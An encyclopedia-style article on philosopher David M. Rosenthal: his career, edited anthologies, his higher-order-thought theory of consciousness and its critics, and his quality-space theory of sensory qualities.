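# The career and work of David M. Rosenthal, philosopher of consciousness

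## Education, university posts and edited books

David M. Rosenthal is an American philosopher of mind and a professor at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY). Since the 1980s he has worked mainly on what makes some of a person's mental states conscious when others are not. His answer is the higher-order-thought theory. According to the summary in *Rosenthal's Higher-Order Thought*, from the television series Closer to Truth, a mental state, such as a sensation or thought, is conscious if one has a further thought that one is in that state.

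Rosenthal is the standard representative of "higher-order" theories of consciousness. A reviewer of Uriah Kriegel's book *Subjective Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credited its basic idea to higher-order theorists and singled out Rosenthal. Kriegel's view is a fair example of how people use Rosenthal's work. He accepts that a conscious state is one that its owner represents as his or her own, but disagrees with Rosenthal about whether a second, separate state does the representing.

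In Rosenthal's usage, a conscious state is a mental state that one is, in a suitable way, aware of being in. "Conscious" here describes the state, not whether the person is awake. For example, someone whose friends notice his annoyance before he does is annoyed, but not consciously until he notices it himself. Cavanna and Nani (2014), in *David Rosenthal*, a chapter in their survey of theories of consciousness, quote this distinction from his 2005 book *Consciousness and Mind*. When a state is conscious, Rosenthal writes, "the individual that's in that state is conscious of it", and when it is not, the individual is in no way conscious of it.

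Rosenthal used blindsight as an illustration in a 1996 piece for general readers of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. People with blindsight have brain damage that stops them from consciously seeing things in part of their visual field. They cannot automatically report what is there, as other people can, but they can respond to it without words. Rosenthal's explanation is that they have no higher-order thought about the visual state, and so have nothing to express in a report.

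Intentional content is what a thought or other mental state is about, or represents to be so. The belief that it is raining and the fear that it is raining have the same content, although believing and fearing are different attitudes. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, a technical term unrelated to doing something on purpose. A mental quality is the property of a perception or sensation that distinguishes, for example, seeing red from seeing green. It is a property of seeing a red tomato, not of the tomato. Many philosophers hold that a mental quality cannot occur without being conscious. Rosenthal thinks it can, so he has separate theories of consciousness and mental qualities.

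### Education

Rosenthal took an A.B. at the University of Chicago and a Ph.D. at Princeton, according to the page *David Rosenthal* on the site of the Helix Center, an interdisciplinary forum where he was a panelist in 2014 and 2020. The contributor notes in *Self, Language, and World* (O'Shea and Rubenstein 2010), a volume to which he contributed, list the same two universities. The ranking site Academic Influence mistakenly credits him with two degrees from Berkeley, though Chicago and Princeton appear a few lines further down the same page.

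Rosenthal was probably born in 1939, the year Cavanna and Nani give. Some sources give 1948, but that is much less likely. The bibliography on the *Wilfrid Sellars* website dates his published letters with Sellars, a leading American philosopher of mind and language, to 1965 and 1966, when someone born in 1948 would have been about seventeen. That person would also have been in their early twenties in 1971, when Rosenthal published his first anthology.

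Rosenthal wrote his doctoral dissertation on the subject of those letters. In the *Selected Publications* on his website, he gives its title as *Intentionality: A Study of the Views of Chisholm and Sellars*. Roderick Chisholm and Sellars had argued by letter in 1956 about the source of intentionality, the property of being about something. They agreed that both thoughts and sentences can have it. Chisholm took the intentionality of thought as basic, and held that words mean something because people use them to express thoughts. Sellars held that we get our idea of a thought's content from the meaning of spoken sentences, so that speech comes first in the order of explanation. The debate was a good place for a young philosopher to start on the question of how thinking, speaking and reporting one's own thoughts are related.

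Over the next decade he continued to write on the same subject and on the mind-body problem, publishing "Talking about Thinking" in 1973, "Mentality and Neutrality" in 1976 and "Keeping Matter in Mind" in 1980. Consciousness became his main subject with "Two Concepts of Consciousness" (1986). That year he also published a long article on intentionality and another on Descartes's theory of judgment.

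### University posts and offices

Rosenthal describes himself on his website as professor of philosophy and of linguistics at the Graduate Center, CUNY's school for doctoral study. The Helix Center's biography lists courtesy appointments in linguistics and cognitive neuroscience, which means he belongs to the faculty of those programmes but his main post is in philosophy.

For years he also ran the Graduate Center's Interdisciplinary Concentration in Cognitive Science, which brings together people from several departments who study the mind. He headed it by 2010, when O'Shea and Rubenstein's volume appeared. CUNY Academic Commons' page *David Rosenthal* still lists him as coordinator, but on his more recent PhilPeople profile he calls himself its former coordinator. He also presented his own work in the programme's speaker series, with a talk in November 2007 against the view that consciousness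 is intrinsic to conscious states and another in December 2008 called "Don't Mind the Gap".

He has held research fellowships at the universities of Bielefeld, Bremen and Oxford, and visiting professorships at Nihon University in Tokyo and Washington University in St. Louis. The Bielefeld fellowship left the clearest mark on his work. The university's Center for Interdisciplinary Research issued six of his papers as numbered reports in 1990, most of them early versions of articles that philosophers now cite under later dates. "The Independence of Consciousness and Sensory Quality" appeared in a journal in 1991, and "Thinking that One Thinks" in a book in 1993. "A Theory of Consciousness", one of the fullest statements of his position, followed in 1997, and "The Colors and Shapes of Visual Experiences" in 1999. A much longer version of "Why Are Verbally Expressed Thoughts Conscious?" was first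 published in *Consciousness and Mind* in 2005. The sixth paper extended his work on Descartes. Most of this work was therefore written by the end of 1990, although the citation dates suggest a decade of gradual development.

In 2008 Rosenthal was president of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, a society of philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and medical researchers. According to the Association's *About Us*, it dates from 1994 and held its first conference in 1997. Some biographies call Rosenthal a founding member. He was not one of the six people who made up the first executive board in 1996, among them the philosophers David Chalmers and Thomas Metzinger, but he may still have joined early, and he was giving papers at its meetings by 1999. Most presidents before him were laboratory scientists. The philosophers among them were Ned Block (2003) and Daniel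 Dennett (2006), who have both argued with Rosenthal in print for decades. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga preceded him, and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi succeeded him.

The association's twelfth annual meeting, held in Taipei in 2008, was its first in Asia. The organisers report in the *ASSC 12 program book* that they received 241 submissions. Rosenthal opened the meeting on the evening of 19 June with a presidential address, "Why Are Mental States Ever Conscious?" He holds that most of the usefulness of perceptions, thoughts and desires does not depend on their being conscious, so he cannot simply answer that they are conscious because it is useful. T. J. Lane presented a poster at the meeting that examined Rosenthal's theory against sleepwalking and dissociative identity disorder. Two years later Rosenthal published a reply to a separate paper on the self by Lane and Caleb Liang,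 who had helped to organise the conference.

The *David Rosenthal* page on Academic Tree, a user-edited genealogy of researchers, lists thirteen doctoral students, dated 2001 to 2013. Josh Weisberg (2007) has become Rosenthal's most regular collaborator and has written several encyclopedia articles on higher-order theories with him. Myrto Mylopoulos (2013) works on people's awareness of their own actions. In 2016 she, Rosenthal and the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger published a paper on the brain activity that comes before spontaneous movements. The list also includes Nada Gligorov (2007) and Ellen Fridland (2010).

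Rosenthal continues to publish. Two of his journal articles appeared in September 2025, one on thought and consciousness and one on Dennett and nonhuman animals, and in April 2026 he contributed the entry on higher-order theories to the *MIT Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*. He has written many such entries, including "Dualism" for the Routledge encyclopedia (1998), "Introspection" for an earlier MIT encyclopedia (1998) and "Consciousness" for the second edition of Macmillan's *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2005). Students who look up his subject may therefore well read his account first, which has helped his theory spread and is a reason to read its critics too.

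### Edited books

Rosenthal's first anthology, *Materialism and the Mind-Body Problem* (1971), dealt with whether the mind is physical, the question that then dominated the philosophy of mind. In the 1950s philosophers such as J. J. C. Smart had proposed that a sensation just is a brain process, as lightning is an electrical discharge. Critics answered that sensations have features no brain process could have, and materialists disagreed about whether to explain such features or deny them. The anthology let students follow a debate that was taking place mostly in journals. Hackett, a publisher of inexpensive texts for students, reissued it in 1987 and published a second edition in 2000. For that edition Rosenthal wrote an addendum to his introduction and, with Gregg Caruso, compiled a bibliography covering the thirty years since the book first appeared.

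Rosenthal edited *Applied Ethics and Ethical Theory* (1988) with Fadlou Shehadi. The book is about how general theories of right and wrong relate to the practical moral problems to which philosophers had begun to apply them. He has otherwise published little on ethics.

Rosenthal returned to his own field with *The Nature of Mind* (1991), a large Oxford University Press reader for courses on the philosophy of mind as a whole. He wrote a general introduction and reprinted his paper "Two Concepts of Consciousness", which begins on page 462. Consciousness was one of the book's many topics, but students could now read a theory of it. The older materialist debate had treated conscious sensations chiefly as a difficulty, the one most likely to defeat the claim that minds are physical. "Two Concepts of Consciousness" proposed an account of what being conscious consists in, which readers could accept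 or reject on its merits.

Rosenthal and Weisberg edited *Consciousness* (2022), a single-topic reader for Wiley-Blackwell. One group of readings takes up the old question about materialism through a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. If she learns something when she first sees red, then it seems that the physical facts were not all the facts. The editors set Jackson's "What Mary Didn't Know" beside replies by materialists. David Lewis argued that Mary gains an ability, such as being able to imagine or recognise red, but no new information. Katalin Balog argues that Mary acquires a new way of thinking about a physical fact she already knew. Near the end of the book, Galen Strawson argues that a consistent materialist has to accept that experience is present in the basic stuff of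 the world, and Fiona Macpherson discusses property dualism, the view that mental properties are something over and above physical ones.

Another group of essays is about what a conscious state is rather than the mind-body problem, and would have been out of place in 1971. Here Block distinguishes what an experience is like from the availability of its content for reasoning and report, which he thinks people confuse because they call both "consciousness". Rosenthal's contribution is "How to Think about Mental Qualities", and some of his sharpest opponents are in the same volume. Fred Dretske argued that a state can be conscious even if its owner is in no way aware of being in it, which contradicts Rosenthal's starting premise. Kriegel, who had interviewed Rosenthal for a website in 2001, defends his own one-state alternative. Weisberg and Mylopoulos, two of Rosenthal's former students, each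 have a chapter on the higher-order approach that he founded.

These books partly reflect Rosenthal's own interests, which had certainly shifted toward consciousness, but others made the same move at about the same time. The annual series *Philosophical Issues* devoted its first volume, in 1991, to consciousness. In 1997 Block, Owen Flanagan and Güven Güzeldere published a large collection called *The Nature of Consciousness*, which included Rosenthal's "A Theory of Consciousness". By then consciousness, once a problem for materialists, had its own anthology, scientific society and annual conference.

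A second book published in 2022, *Qualitative Consciousness: Themes from the Philosophy of David Rosenthal*, was about Rosenthal's work. Weisberg edited it for Cambridge University Press. The title refers to the consciousness of states that have mental qualities, such as pains and visual experiences of colour, a topic that involves both of his theories. Rosenthal contributed a chapter of nearly thirty pages, "Mental Appearance and Mental Reality", on the difference between the states people are in and the states they seem to themselves to be in.

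## The higher-order-thought theory of consciousness

### Sellars's ancestors

Rosenthal's correspondence with Sellars, from 1965 and 1966, fills more than forty pages of Ausonio Marras's anthology *Intentionality, Mind, and Language* (1972), which also contains Sellars's earlier correspondence with Chisholm.

Sellars has had a lasting influence on Rosenthal. In *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, Rosenthal (2025) still defends Sellars's side of that debate and argues that it leads naturally to the higher-order-thought theory, although Sellars himself gave no account of consciousness.

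Sellars presented his view in 1956 as a story about imaginary ancestors of ours. They have thoughts and put them into words, but they are not aware of having thoughts or even that thoughts exist. They still understand one another, because they know how each remark connects with other remarks, with what people do and with what is going on around them. But they cannot explain why people say things when they do. A genius among them, whom Sellars calls Jones, proposes that when someone says "It's raining", a state inside the speaker causes the remark. Jones can describe this state only by the remark it causes, so he calls it an it's-raining state. He now has the concept of a thought, which he did not get by looking into his own mind.

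Rosenthal agrees with Chisholm that meaningful speech requires a thought behind it, but with Sellars that we learn from speech what thoughts are. He objects to the more common view that we learn this from our own conscious thoughts. To be aware of a thought as the thought that it is raining, he argues, one must already have the concept of a thought, and nobody has explained how consciousness could supply it. He also points out that we take other people's thoughts to be the same kind of thing as our own, which would be puzzling if each of us had learned about thoughts only from our own conscious thoughts.

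The concept might instead be innate. Without independent support for this idea, Rosenthal dismisses it as "a colorful way of saying we have no explanation". That seems too quick, since developmental psychologists still disagree about how much infants understand about other minds without being taught.

At first, Jones's companions apply his theory to themselves as they would to anyone else, by observing speech and behavior. Later they learn to report their own thoughts without observing themselves. Rosenthal compares this to genes, which biologists first posited to explain inheritance and later saw under the microscope.

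On Jones's theory, every sincere remark expresses a thought with the same content. Rosenthal adds that a sincere "I think it's raining" must therefore express the thought that one thinks it is raining. This is a higher-order thought (HOT), a thought that one is oneself in a certain mental state. Anyone who has such a thought without observing himself is aware of his own thinking in a way that seems direct, and Rosenthal holds that this is what it is for the thinking to be conscious.

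It is debatable how much of this Sellars had already proposed. Rosenthal finds Sellars's remarks on the subject "extremely abbreviated". Knappik, in *Sellars on Self-Knowledge*, attributes to Sellars an elaborate theory of how people know their own thoughts, but treats its relation to what experience feels like as a further question.

### The theory step by step

The theory does not depend on the story about Jones. Someone who thought that the concept of a thought was innate could accept it.

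The theory begins with the observation, illustrated by the annoyed man, that a state is not conscious if one is in no way aware of being in it. In *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, Rosenthal and Weisberg use the term "Transitivity Principle" for the view that a state's being conscious consists in one's being conscious of it. This claim is stronger than the observation, which shows only that awareness of a state is necessary for it to be conscious. Critics have pointed out that being aware of a stone does not make the stone conscious. Rosenthal replies that the theory concerns awareness of oneself as being in a state, and a stone is not a state that anyone is in.

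Dretske denied that a mental state is conscious only if its owner is aware of it. Suppose someone looks at two pictures that differ only in that one has an extra spot. She sees every spot clearly but does not notice the difference. Dretske concluded that her conscious experiences differ in a way she is not aware of, and so a state can be conscious without its owner being aware of it. Rosenthal answers that she is aware of her experience of the extra spot, but not as what makes the two pictures different. This seems right, and it means that Dretske's example does not refute the claim.

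We are aware of things either by perceiving them or by having thoughts about them as present. David Armstrong and William Lycan thought that we are aware of our own mental states through an inner sense, something like perception. Rosenthal objects that each sense has its own mental qualities, and we find no extra qualities by which we sense our sensations. He concludes that we are aware of our mental states by having thoughts about them.

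A thought that one is in a state does not always make that state conscious. If a man's friends notice that he is annoyed and he takes their word for it, he believes that he is annoyed, but his annoyance is still not conscious. In 1986 Rosenthal excluded such cases by requiring that the higher-order thought not depend on inference or perception. He now requires only that it not seem to the person to depend on them. The new condition is easier to meet, because a thought may depend on a good deal of unconscious inference without seeming to.

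Many people object that they rarely notice having thoughts about their own mental states. Rosenthal would expect this, because a higher-order thought is itself conscious only if one has a third-order thought about it, and usually one does not. This also prevents a regress, since if every higher-order thought had to be conscious, each would need another above it, without end. But because these thoughts are usually not conscious, nobody can check the theory just by looking inward, and the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

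Introspection occurs when a HOT is itself conscious. A driver who stops at a traffic light sees red consciously, but her attention is on the light. If she starts to consider how the red looks to her, a third-order thought makes her aware of her own awareness of seeing it. Rosenthal can therefore say that ordinary conscious experience involves HOTs without saying that people constantly introspect.

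### The argument from speech

Rosenthal's main evidence for higher-order thoughts comes from the difference between expressing a mental state and reporting it. "It's raining" expresses the thought that it is raining, but the sentence is about the weather and is true only if it is raining. "I think it's raining" reports that thought, so it is about the speaker and can be true even when it isn't raining.

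We usually find out whether someone's mental state is conscious by asking them. In *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, Rosenthal (2025) explains why their answer is good evidence. Someone who says "I see a light" expresses the thought that she sees a light, and this thought is her awareness of seeing it. Dennett held that there is no fact about what is conscious apart from effects such as reports and memories. Rosenthal thinks Dennett mistook a way of detecting conscious states for what makes them conscious, since most conscious states are never reported.

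The argument works well for states that people report, but it is weaker for those they don't report, because the higher-order thought might form only when someone asks about the state. Peter Carruthers has defended a theory of roughly this kind, on which a state is conscious if it is available to higher-order thought, whether or not such a thought occurs. Rosenthal replies that being disposed to have a thought about something does not make one aware of it. His reply is plausible, but it relies on the Transitivity Principle and not on any fact about speech.

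Rosenthal also uses the distinction to explain why thoughts that people put into words always seem to be conscious. Someone who picks up an umbrella on the way out may be acting on an unconscious thought that it will rain. If he says "It's going to rain" and means it, he knows that he thinks so. Yet his remark is about the weather rather than his thought, so it is not obvious why the thought should be conscious when he expresses it in words.

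The explanation begins with the observation that whenever it is appropriate to say "It's raining", it is about equally appropriate to say "I think it's raining", and the reverse. For people who have the concept of a thought, moving between the two remarks becomes a habit. According to Rosenthal, a person who says "It's raining" could as readily have said "I think it's raining", and so must have had the thought that the second remark expresses, which is a higher-order thought (HOT). The same habit operates when someone is inclined to speak but does not, so the more strongly a person is inclined to voice a thought, the more likely it is to be conscious.

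This explanation is incomplete, because someone who could readily have said "I think it's raining" could readily have had the HOT, but may not actually have had it. Rosenthal's theory requires an actual HOT, since he rejects Carruthers's view that an available one is enough. The habit may well produce actual HOTs, but this is a psychological conjecture, and the facts about what it is appropriate to say do not establish it.

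Lies are another difficulty, since a liar who says "It's raining" has no such thought to be conscious of. Rosenthal holds that the liar only pretends to express a thought, much as an actor does, and does not mean anything by the words. This preserves his generalization, but most people would say that liars mean what they say and know it to be false.

The argument also applies to a puzzle about assertion that the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. "It's raining but I don't think it is" can be true, because it often rains without one's thinking so, yet nobody can sincerely assert it. On Rosenthal's account, "It's raining" and "I think it's raining" are true under different conditions but appropriate to say in the same circumstances. Any situation that makes it right to say "It's raining" therefore makes it wrong to add "but I don't think it is", because the speaker would be expressing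 a thought and denying that he has it.

Rosenthal published two papers on Moore's paradox in 1995, one of them in the same issue of *Philosophical Studies* as a paper by Sydney Shoemaker that drew a stronger conclusion from the paradox. Shoemaker argued that a rational person who has the concept of belief and believes something must also believe that she believes it. That would leave little room for unconscious beliefs in rational people. Rosenthal's explanation leaves plenty of room for them, because it attributes the absurdity to limits on what people can sincerely say. However, it seems just as absurd to think silently that it is raining but that one does not think so. Rosenthal can extend his explanation to this case if conscious thinking inherits the standards of speech, as one would expect if Sellars was right about the origin of the concept of a thought.

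### From "Two Concepts of Consciousness" to *Consciousness and Mind*

Much of "Two Concepts of Consciousness," published in *Philosophical Studies* in May 1986, is about why a theory of consciousness had seemed impossible. On what Rosenthal calls the Cartesian picture, a state is mental because it is conscious. Explaining consciousness in terms of mental states would then be circular, and he thought that nothing outside the mind could explain it either.

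Rosenthal preferred a view that he traced to Aristotle, on which a state is mental if it has either intentional content or a sensory quality, such as the painfulness of a pain. On this view, some mental states are conscious and some are not, so one can first say what mental states are and then say what distinguishes the conscious ones. The view makes it possible to explain consciousness, but that does not prove it true, since a Cartesian could reply that consciousness has no explanation. Rosenthal had better evidence in everyday cases like that of the annoyed man.

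The 1986 version also included the hypothesis that a mental state causes the HOT about it. Rosenthal later dropped it. This was an important change because the hypothesis ruled out HOTs about states that do not exist.

Two of the Bielefeld preprints, "Thinking that One Thinks" and "Why Are Verbally Expressed Thoughts Conscious?", develop the argument from speech. Rosenthal and Dennett first talked at length about consciousness in Bielefeld in the spring of 1990.

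*Consciousness and Mind* (2005) collects thirteen papers from nearly twenty years, two previously unpublished. The first four include a lightly revised "Two Concepts of Consciousness", "Thinking that One Thinks", and papers on intentionality and introspection. The next three are about mental qualities. Five more concern speech and the interpretation of one's own mind, including the work on Moore's paradox and two papers on Dennett. The last chapter is about why a person's many conscious states seem to belong to a single self.

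The book is the standard reference for the theory, but it is a collection of papers from different stages of Rosenthal's thinking. It leaves out "A Theory of Consciousness", which is probably a better place to start.

### Misrepresentation and the exchange with Block

Like any thought, a HOT can be wrong. It misrepresents when it describes one's mental state wrongly or describes a state that does not exist. Rosenthal's favourite example is that dental patients sometimes complain of pain under the drill when the nerve is dead or anaesthetised and no pain signal can be reaching the brain. The usual explanation is that they feel vibration and fear and mistake these for pain. Once patients hear this explanation, the drilling may no longer seem painful, although they still remember the earlier drilling as painful. Rosenthal concludes that what an experience is like for someone depends on the HOT,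 even when the HOT is mistaken.

In "The Higher Order Approach to Consciousness Is Defunct" (2011), Block argued that this conclusion makes the theory incoherent. Suppose someone has a HOT that she is seeing red, but has no perception of red. Rosenthal says that for her it is just like consciously seeing red. According to Block, she is then having a conscious experience, so some state of hers must be conscious. It cannot be the perception, which does not exist, or the HOT, because a state is conscious only if one has a HOT about it, and she has no HOT about that HOT.

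Block objected to the theory as an account of what experience feels like. He did not object to a modest version that describes how people are aware of their own mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* lists what experience feels like as the hardest thing for such theories to explain.

Rosenthal and Weisberg replied in the same issue of *Analysis*. Rosenthal argued in "Exaggerated Reports" that consciousness is a matter of how one's mental life appears to one. The woman's conscious state is the one she seems to herself to be in, and a state can appear to exist when it does not. Weisberg argued that Block used "what it's like" in two senses. In the ordinary sense, it means how things seem to the person, and a HOT is enough for that. Block's argument needs a second sense, in which the feel of an experience is a real feature of some state,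 regardless of how things seem to the person. Rosenthal and Weisberg never accepted that such a feature exists.

These replies clear the theory of contradiction, but they change what it is about. In 1986, being conscious was a property that some existing mental states had because of their relation to a HOT. Now a "conscious state" may be one that nobody is in. Jacob Berger, who has written with Rosenthal, accepted this consequence and argued in 2014 that consciousness is not a property of states. People who are sure that a felt pain must be something real will not be persuaded, and Rosenthal's reply offers them little beyond the general point that appearances can mislead.

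Lane and a co-author raised a similar problem about radical confabulation, in which people sincerely describe experiences they seem unable to have. For example, some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. Lane and the co-author argue that the theory fails in such cases whether a conscious state consists of the HOT alone or of the HOT together with the state it is about, and that allowing both possibilities explains nothing more.

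On Kriegel's self-representational view, a conscious perception of red represents both the red thing and itself, so the state that one is aware of always exists. The perception could still represent itself wrongly, for instance as a perception of orange, so the view solves only part of the problem. Rosenthal also argues that a conscious state and the awareness of it are separate states. Someone who consciously doubts that it is raining is uncertain about the rain but not about having the doubt, and Rosenthal thinks that a single state cannot involve both attitudes.

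### Animals and infants

A HOT requires some concept of the state that one is in. Babies and most animals do not seem to have concepts of seeing or of pain, so the theory appears to imply that their pains are not conscious. Many philosophers regard this implication as a refutation. In the 2022 volume on Rosenthal's work, Dennett challenged him to show that animals without language have HOTs, though Dennett himself doubted that animals have conscious states. Rosenthal published his reply after Dennett died in 2024.

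Rosenthal treats sensations and thoughts separately. A baby has to learn that the sight of its mother's face goes with the sound of her voice, and which sights go with which feelings of touch or pain. No single sense can register these connections, so the baby must have simple thoughts that one kind of sensation goes with another. Rosenthal counts these as higher-order thoughts. Animals have to match their senses too, so many of their sensations are probably conscious as well. He adds that great apes and some monkeys can monitor their own cognitive processes, and that chimpanzees keep track of what other chimpanzees can see, which suggests that these animals can have thoughts about mental states.

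The baby's thoughts, however, may not be about sensations. It could learn that this face goes with this voice, which is a fact about its mother, without ever thinking about seeing or hearing. Rosenthal replies that the baby has access to faces and voices only through its sensations. But people can think about what they perceive without thinking about perceiving it. Sellars held that we understand the colours of objects before we understand our sensations of colour, and Rosenthal accepts much of that view. It would be odd if babies understood their sensations first.

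Rosenthal accepts the implication for thoughts. He believes that HOTs about thoughts arise through language, so babies and animals think but never consciously. He argues that most people have no firm opinion against this, because they are sure that a dog's pain is conscious but much less sure that its thoughts are. This is a fair description of common opinion, though some people would disagree.

He also looks for experimental evidence. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig reported in 1995 on three macaques that were blind on one side after surgery on the visual cortex. The monkeys had learned to touch the place on a screen where a stimulus appeared. Sometimes they could also touch another place to indicate there had been none. When a stimulus appeared on the blind side, they chose "none" whenever they could, and otherwise often touched the correct place. They never chose "none" for stimuli on the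 sighted side. Rosenthal infers that they saw unconsciously on the blind side and consciously on the other.

The experiment is good evidence that the monkeys' vision differed between the two sides. It is weaker evidence of consciousness, because a strong unconscious signal might also lead a monkey to touch the right place and ignore the "none" option. Rosenthal himself describes Helen, a macaque whose visual cortex researchers removed in the 1960s. She learned to walk around obstacles and catch flies in midair, and he is certain that she did so without conscious sight.

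Rosenthal does not think the ethical treatment of animals should wait for an answer. He writes that conscious pain is worse, but that even unconscious pain would disrupt an animal's life, and the animal would want it to stop.

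## The quality-space theory of sensation and perception

Rosenthal's theory of mental qualities aims to explain what makes a perception a perception of red rather than green, even when it is unconscious. Suppose a red light flashes too briefly for someone to notice it, but she guesses its colour correctly. Rosenthal would say that she saw the light unconsciously. What the experience was like for her cannot explain why it was a perception of red, because it was not like anything. The HOT theory cannot explain this either, since it is only about what makes a perception conscious.

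According to Rosenthal's *Qualities and Consciousness* (2023), the most widely accepted view is that mental qualities are always conscious. His *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities* (2025) suggests that this view arose from a mistake about physics. Galileo taught that mathematics can describe all of physical reality. Some people thought that it could not describe colours as they look to us, and concluded that colours exist only in the mind. Since they were thinking of colours as they look, they assumed that colours in the mind are conscious. Rosenthal replies that we ordinarily think tomatoes stay red when nobody is looking, so there was never any need to conclude that colours exist only in the mind. This account may explain the view's appeal, but it does not show that the view is false.

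His main argument is that mental qualities enable us to tell things apart. When we consciously distinguish red from green, we do so because seeing red differs in quality from seeing green. Unconscious perception allows many of the same distinctions, so Rosenthal infers that unconscious perceptions differ in quality too. An opponent could say that nonmental brain processes make the unconscious distinctions. Rosenthal answers that such processes could then make the conscious ones as well, which would leave conscious mental qualities with no role in telling things apart. That doesn't quite follow, because the brain might make the same distinctions in two ways. But the opponent can't rule out unconscious qualities by introspection, which wouldn't reveal them even if they existed.

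### Constructing a quality space

A just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest difference between two stimuli that a perceiver can detect. Experimenters usually establish it statistically, for example by counting two shades as different if the person tells them apart in at least half the trials. The person may believe she is only guessing, so the method also works for unconscious perception. One could start from any shade, change it by one JND, change the new shade by another, and continue in every direction until the stimulus is no longer visible. The result would be a map of all the colours this person can tell apart.

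The following table is an illustration with invented numbers. It gives the smallest number of JND steps between five shades for an imaginary perceiver.

| | Red | Vermilion | Orange | Yellow | Peach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 8 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Vermilion | 8 | 0 | 12 | 32 | 19 |
| Orange | 20 | 12 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Yellow | 40 | 32 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Peach | 25 | 19 | 15 | 25 | 0 |

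Red, vermilion, orange and yellow fit on a line because the steps between neighbouring colours (8, 12 and 20) add up to the 40 steps between red and yellow. Peach is 25 steps from both red and yellow, but the only point on the line equally far from both is orange, which is 20 steps from each. Peach therefore has to go to one side of orange, so the map needs a second dimension, in this case paleness. A map of all colours needs three dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness.

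So far this is a map of stimuli. Rosenthal argues that a person can tell two shades apart only if they put her in different mental states. Mental qualities are the properties in which those states differ, so there must be one for each shade on the map. They must also be spaced as the shades are, with mental red 8 steps from mental vermilion and 20 from mental orange. Rosenthal infers this map of mental qualities from the map of stimuli as the best explanation of what the person can do, so nobody has to compare the two maps by introspection.

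Lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly alike, in which case they share one place in the quality space and produce the same mental quality. A harder case for the theory arises when someone can't tell shade A from B, or B from C, but can tell A from C. To allow for this, Rosenthal adapts an idea from Lee's *Modeling Mental Qualities* (2021) and represents each quality as a small region that can overlap with others, rather than as a point.

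Rosenthal had the basic idea by 1991. In *Consciousness and Mind* he called it the homomorphism theory, after the mathematical term for a mapping that preserves structure, and by the 2010 paper "How to Think about Mental Qualities" he was calling it quality-space theory. His view of what fixes a quality has also changed. In 2014 he and two co-authors held that a colour has its place only in relation to the others in the space. He now holds that its immediate neighbours are enough to fix its place, and that the similarity of more distant colours depends only on the number of just-noticeable differences between them. This is an improvement, because discovering a new shade of green should not change what it is to see red.

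### Telling the senses apart

In "Quality Spaces and Sensory Modalities" (2015), and again in 2025, Rosenthal uses JND steps to distinguish the senses. Two stimuli belong to the same sense if one can get from one to the other in these barely noticeable steps. No such steps lead from any of the five shades to a sound, since however one changes a colour, it never becomes hard to tell from a trumpet note. Other philosophers distinguish the senses partly by what seeing and hearing are like. If Rosenthal did the same, his theory would depend on consciousness.

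Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, apply the just-noticeable-difference (JND) test to a receptor that responds to both heat and capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot. If each receptor served a single sense, we would detect heat and capsaicin by the same sense. The test instead assigns them to two senses, because nobody can gradually turn capsaicin into heat.

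The test has trouble with mixtures. Vanillin has a smell but no taste, and sugar has a taste but no smell. If someone takes mixtures of them by mouth, an experimenter could probably go from pure vanillin to pure sugar in steps too small to notice, and the test would then count smell and taste as one sense. Young and colleagues avoid this by excluding such mixtures, but that requires already knowing which substances people smell and which they taste. A red light that fades while a trumpet note grows louder also changes in tiny steps, so even colour and sound need a rule about which stimuli one may combine. The paper suggests looking for such a rule in the role that mental qualities play in perception, but does not provide one.

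Rosenthal also thinks that each sense has its own mental qualities of shape, size and location. We see a shape through boundaries between colours and feel it through differences in pressure. Austen Clark, who has developed his own quality-space theory, disagrees, arguing that nothing in the quality of a tone makes it a tone from one place rather than another. Rosenthal replies that this only shows location is not part of pitch or loudness. People can tell sounds apart by location, and on his theory that is enough for hearing to have a mental quality of location.

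### Smell

People can distinguish about 340,000 tones and between 2.3 and 7.5 million colours. The number of smells is probably much larger. Young and colleagues calculate that a thousand odorous molecules can form about 3 × 10²³ ten-molecule mixtures. Even if each mixture smelled the same as a trillion others, there would be about 300 billion smells.

According to "Quality-Space Theory in Olfaction," there was no known attempt to map smells by just noticeable differences (JNDs), and earlier attempts by other methods had failed. The paper attributes this to the size of the task and estimates how many dimensions a map would need. Two molecules and their mixtures fill a line, four fill a square and eight fill a cube, so a thousand would need about ten dimensions. This estimate looks too low because the diagonals of a square cross. Where they cross, a mixture of one pair of molecules would smell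 the same as a mixture of the other pair, and the paper reports no known case of this. Keeping all mixtures of four molecules apart takes three dimensions, and for a thousand molecules it could take 999. The theory can allow any number of dimensions, but nobody is likely to map such a space soon.

In one experiment, conditioning taught people to tell apart mirror-image molecules that used to smell the same to them, but they still reported that the two smelled alike. On Rosenthal's theory, the molecules must now produce different mental qualities. He and his co-authors reply that people are not aware of the difference. The theory allows this, but then reports of no difference can never count against it.

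### How people are aware of mental qualities

Consciously seeing a red tomato involves a higher-order thought (HOT) that one is in a state with a certain mental quality. People have concepts for only a few of the millions of colours they can distinguish, so it is not obvious how a HOT could be about one exact shade. Rosenthal answers that we are aware of a quality by its place among others. In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal (2025) point out that we can think of a shade as brighter than another, or as closer to the colour of a familiar object.

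This would explain why people describe experiences by comparison, such as by saying that a yellow was more like a lemon than a canary, and why experiences seem impossible to describe one at a time. Rosenthal thinks comparisons can tell you a good deal about conscious experience, whereas Block once answered the question of what it is with Louis Armstrong's remark about jazz, that if you have to ask, you will never know.

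Novices often cannot tell two wines apart until someone teaches them words for the difference. Rosenthal thinks the wines produced different mental qualities all along and the words made the novices aware of the difference. The words might instead draw attention to certain flavours and so change the qualities themselves.

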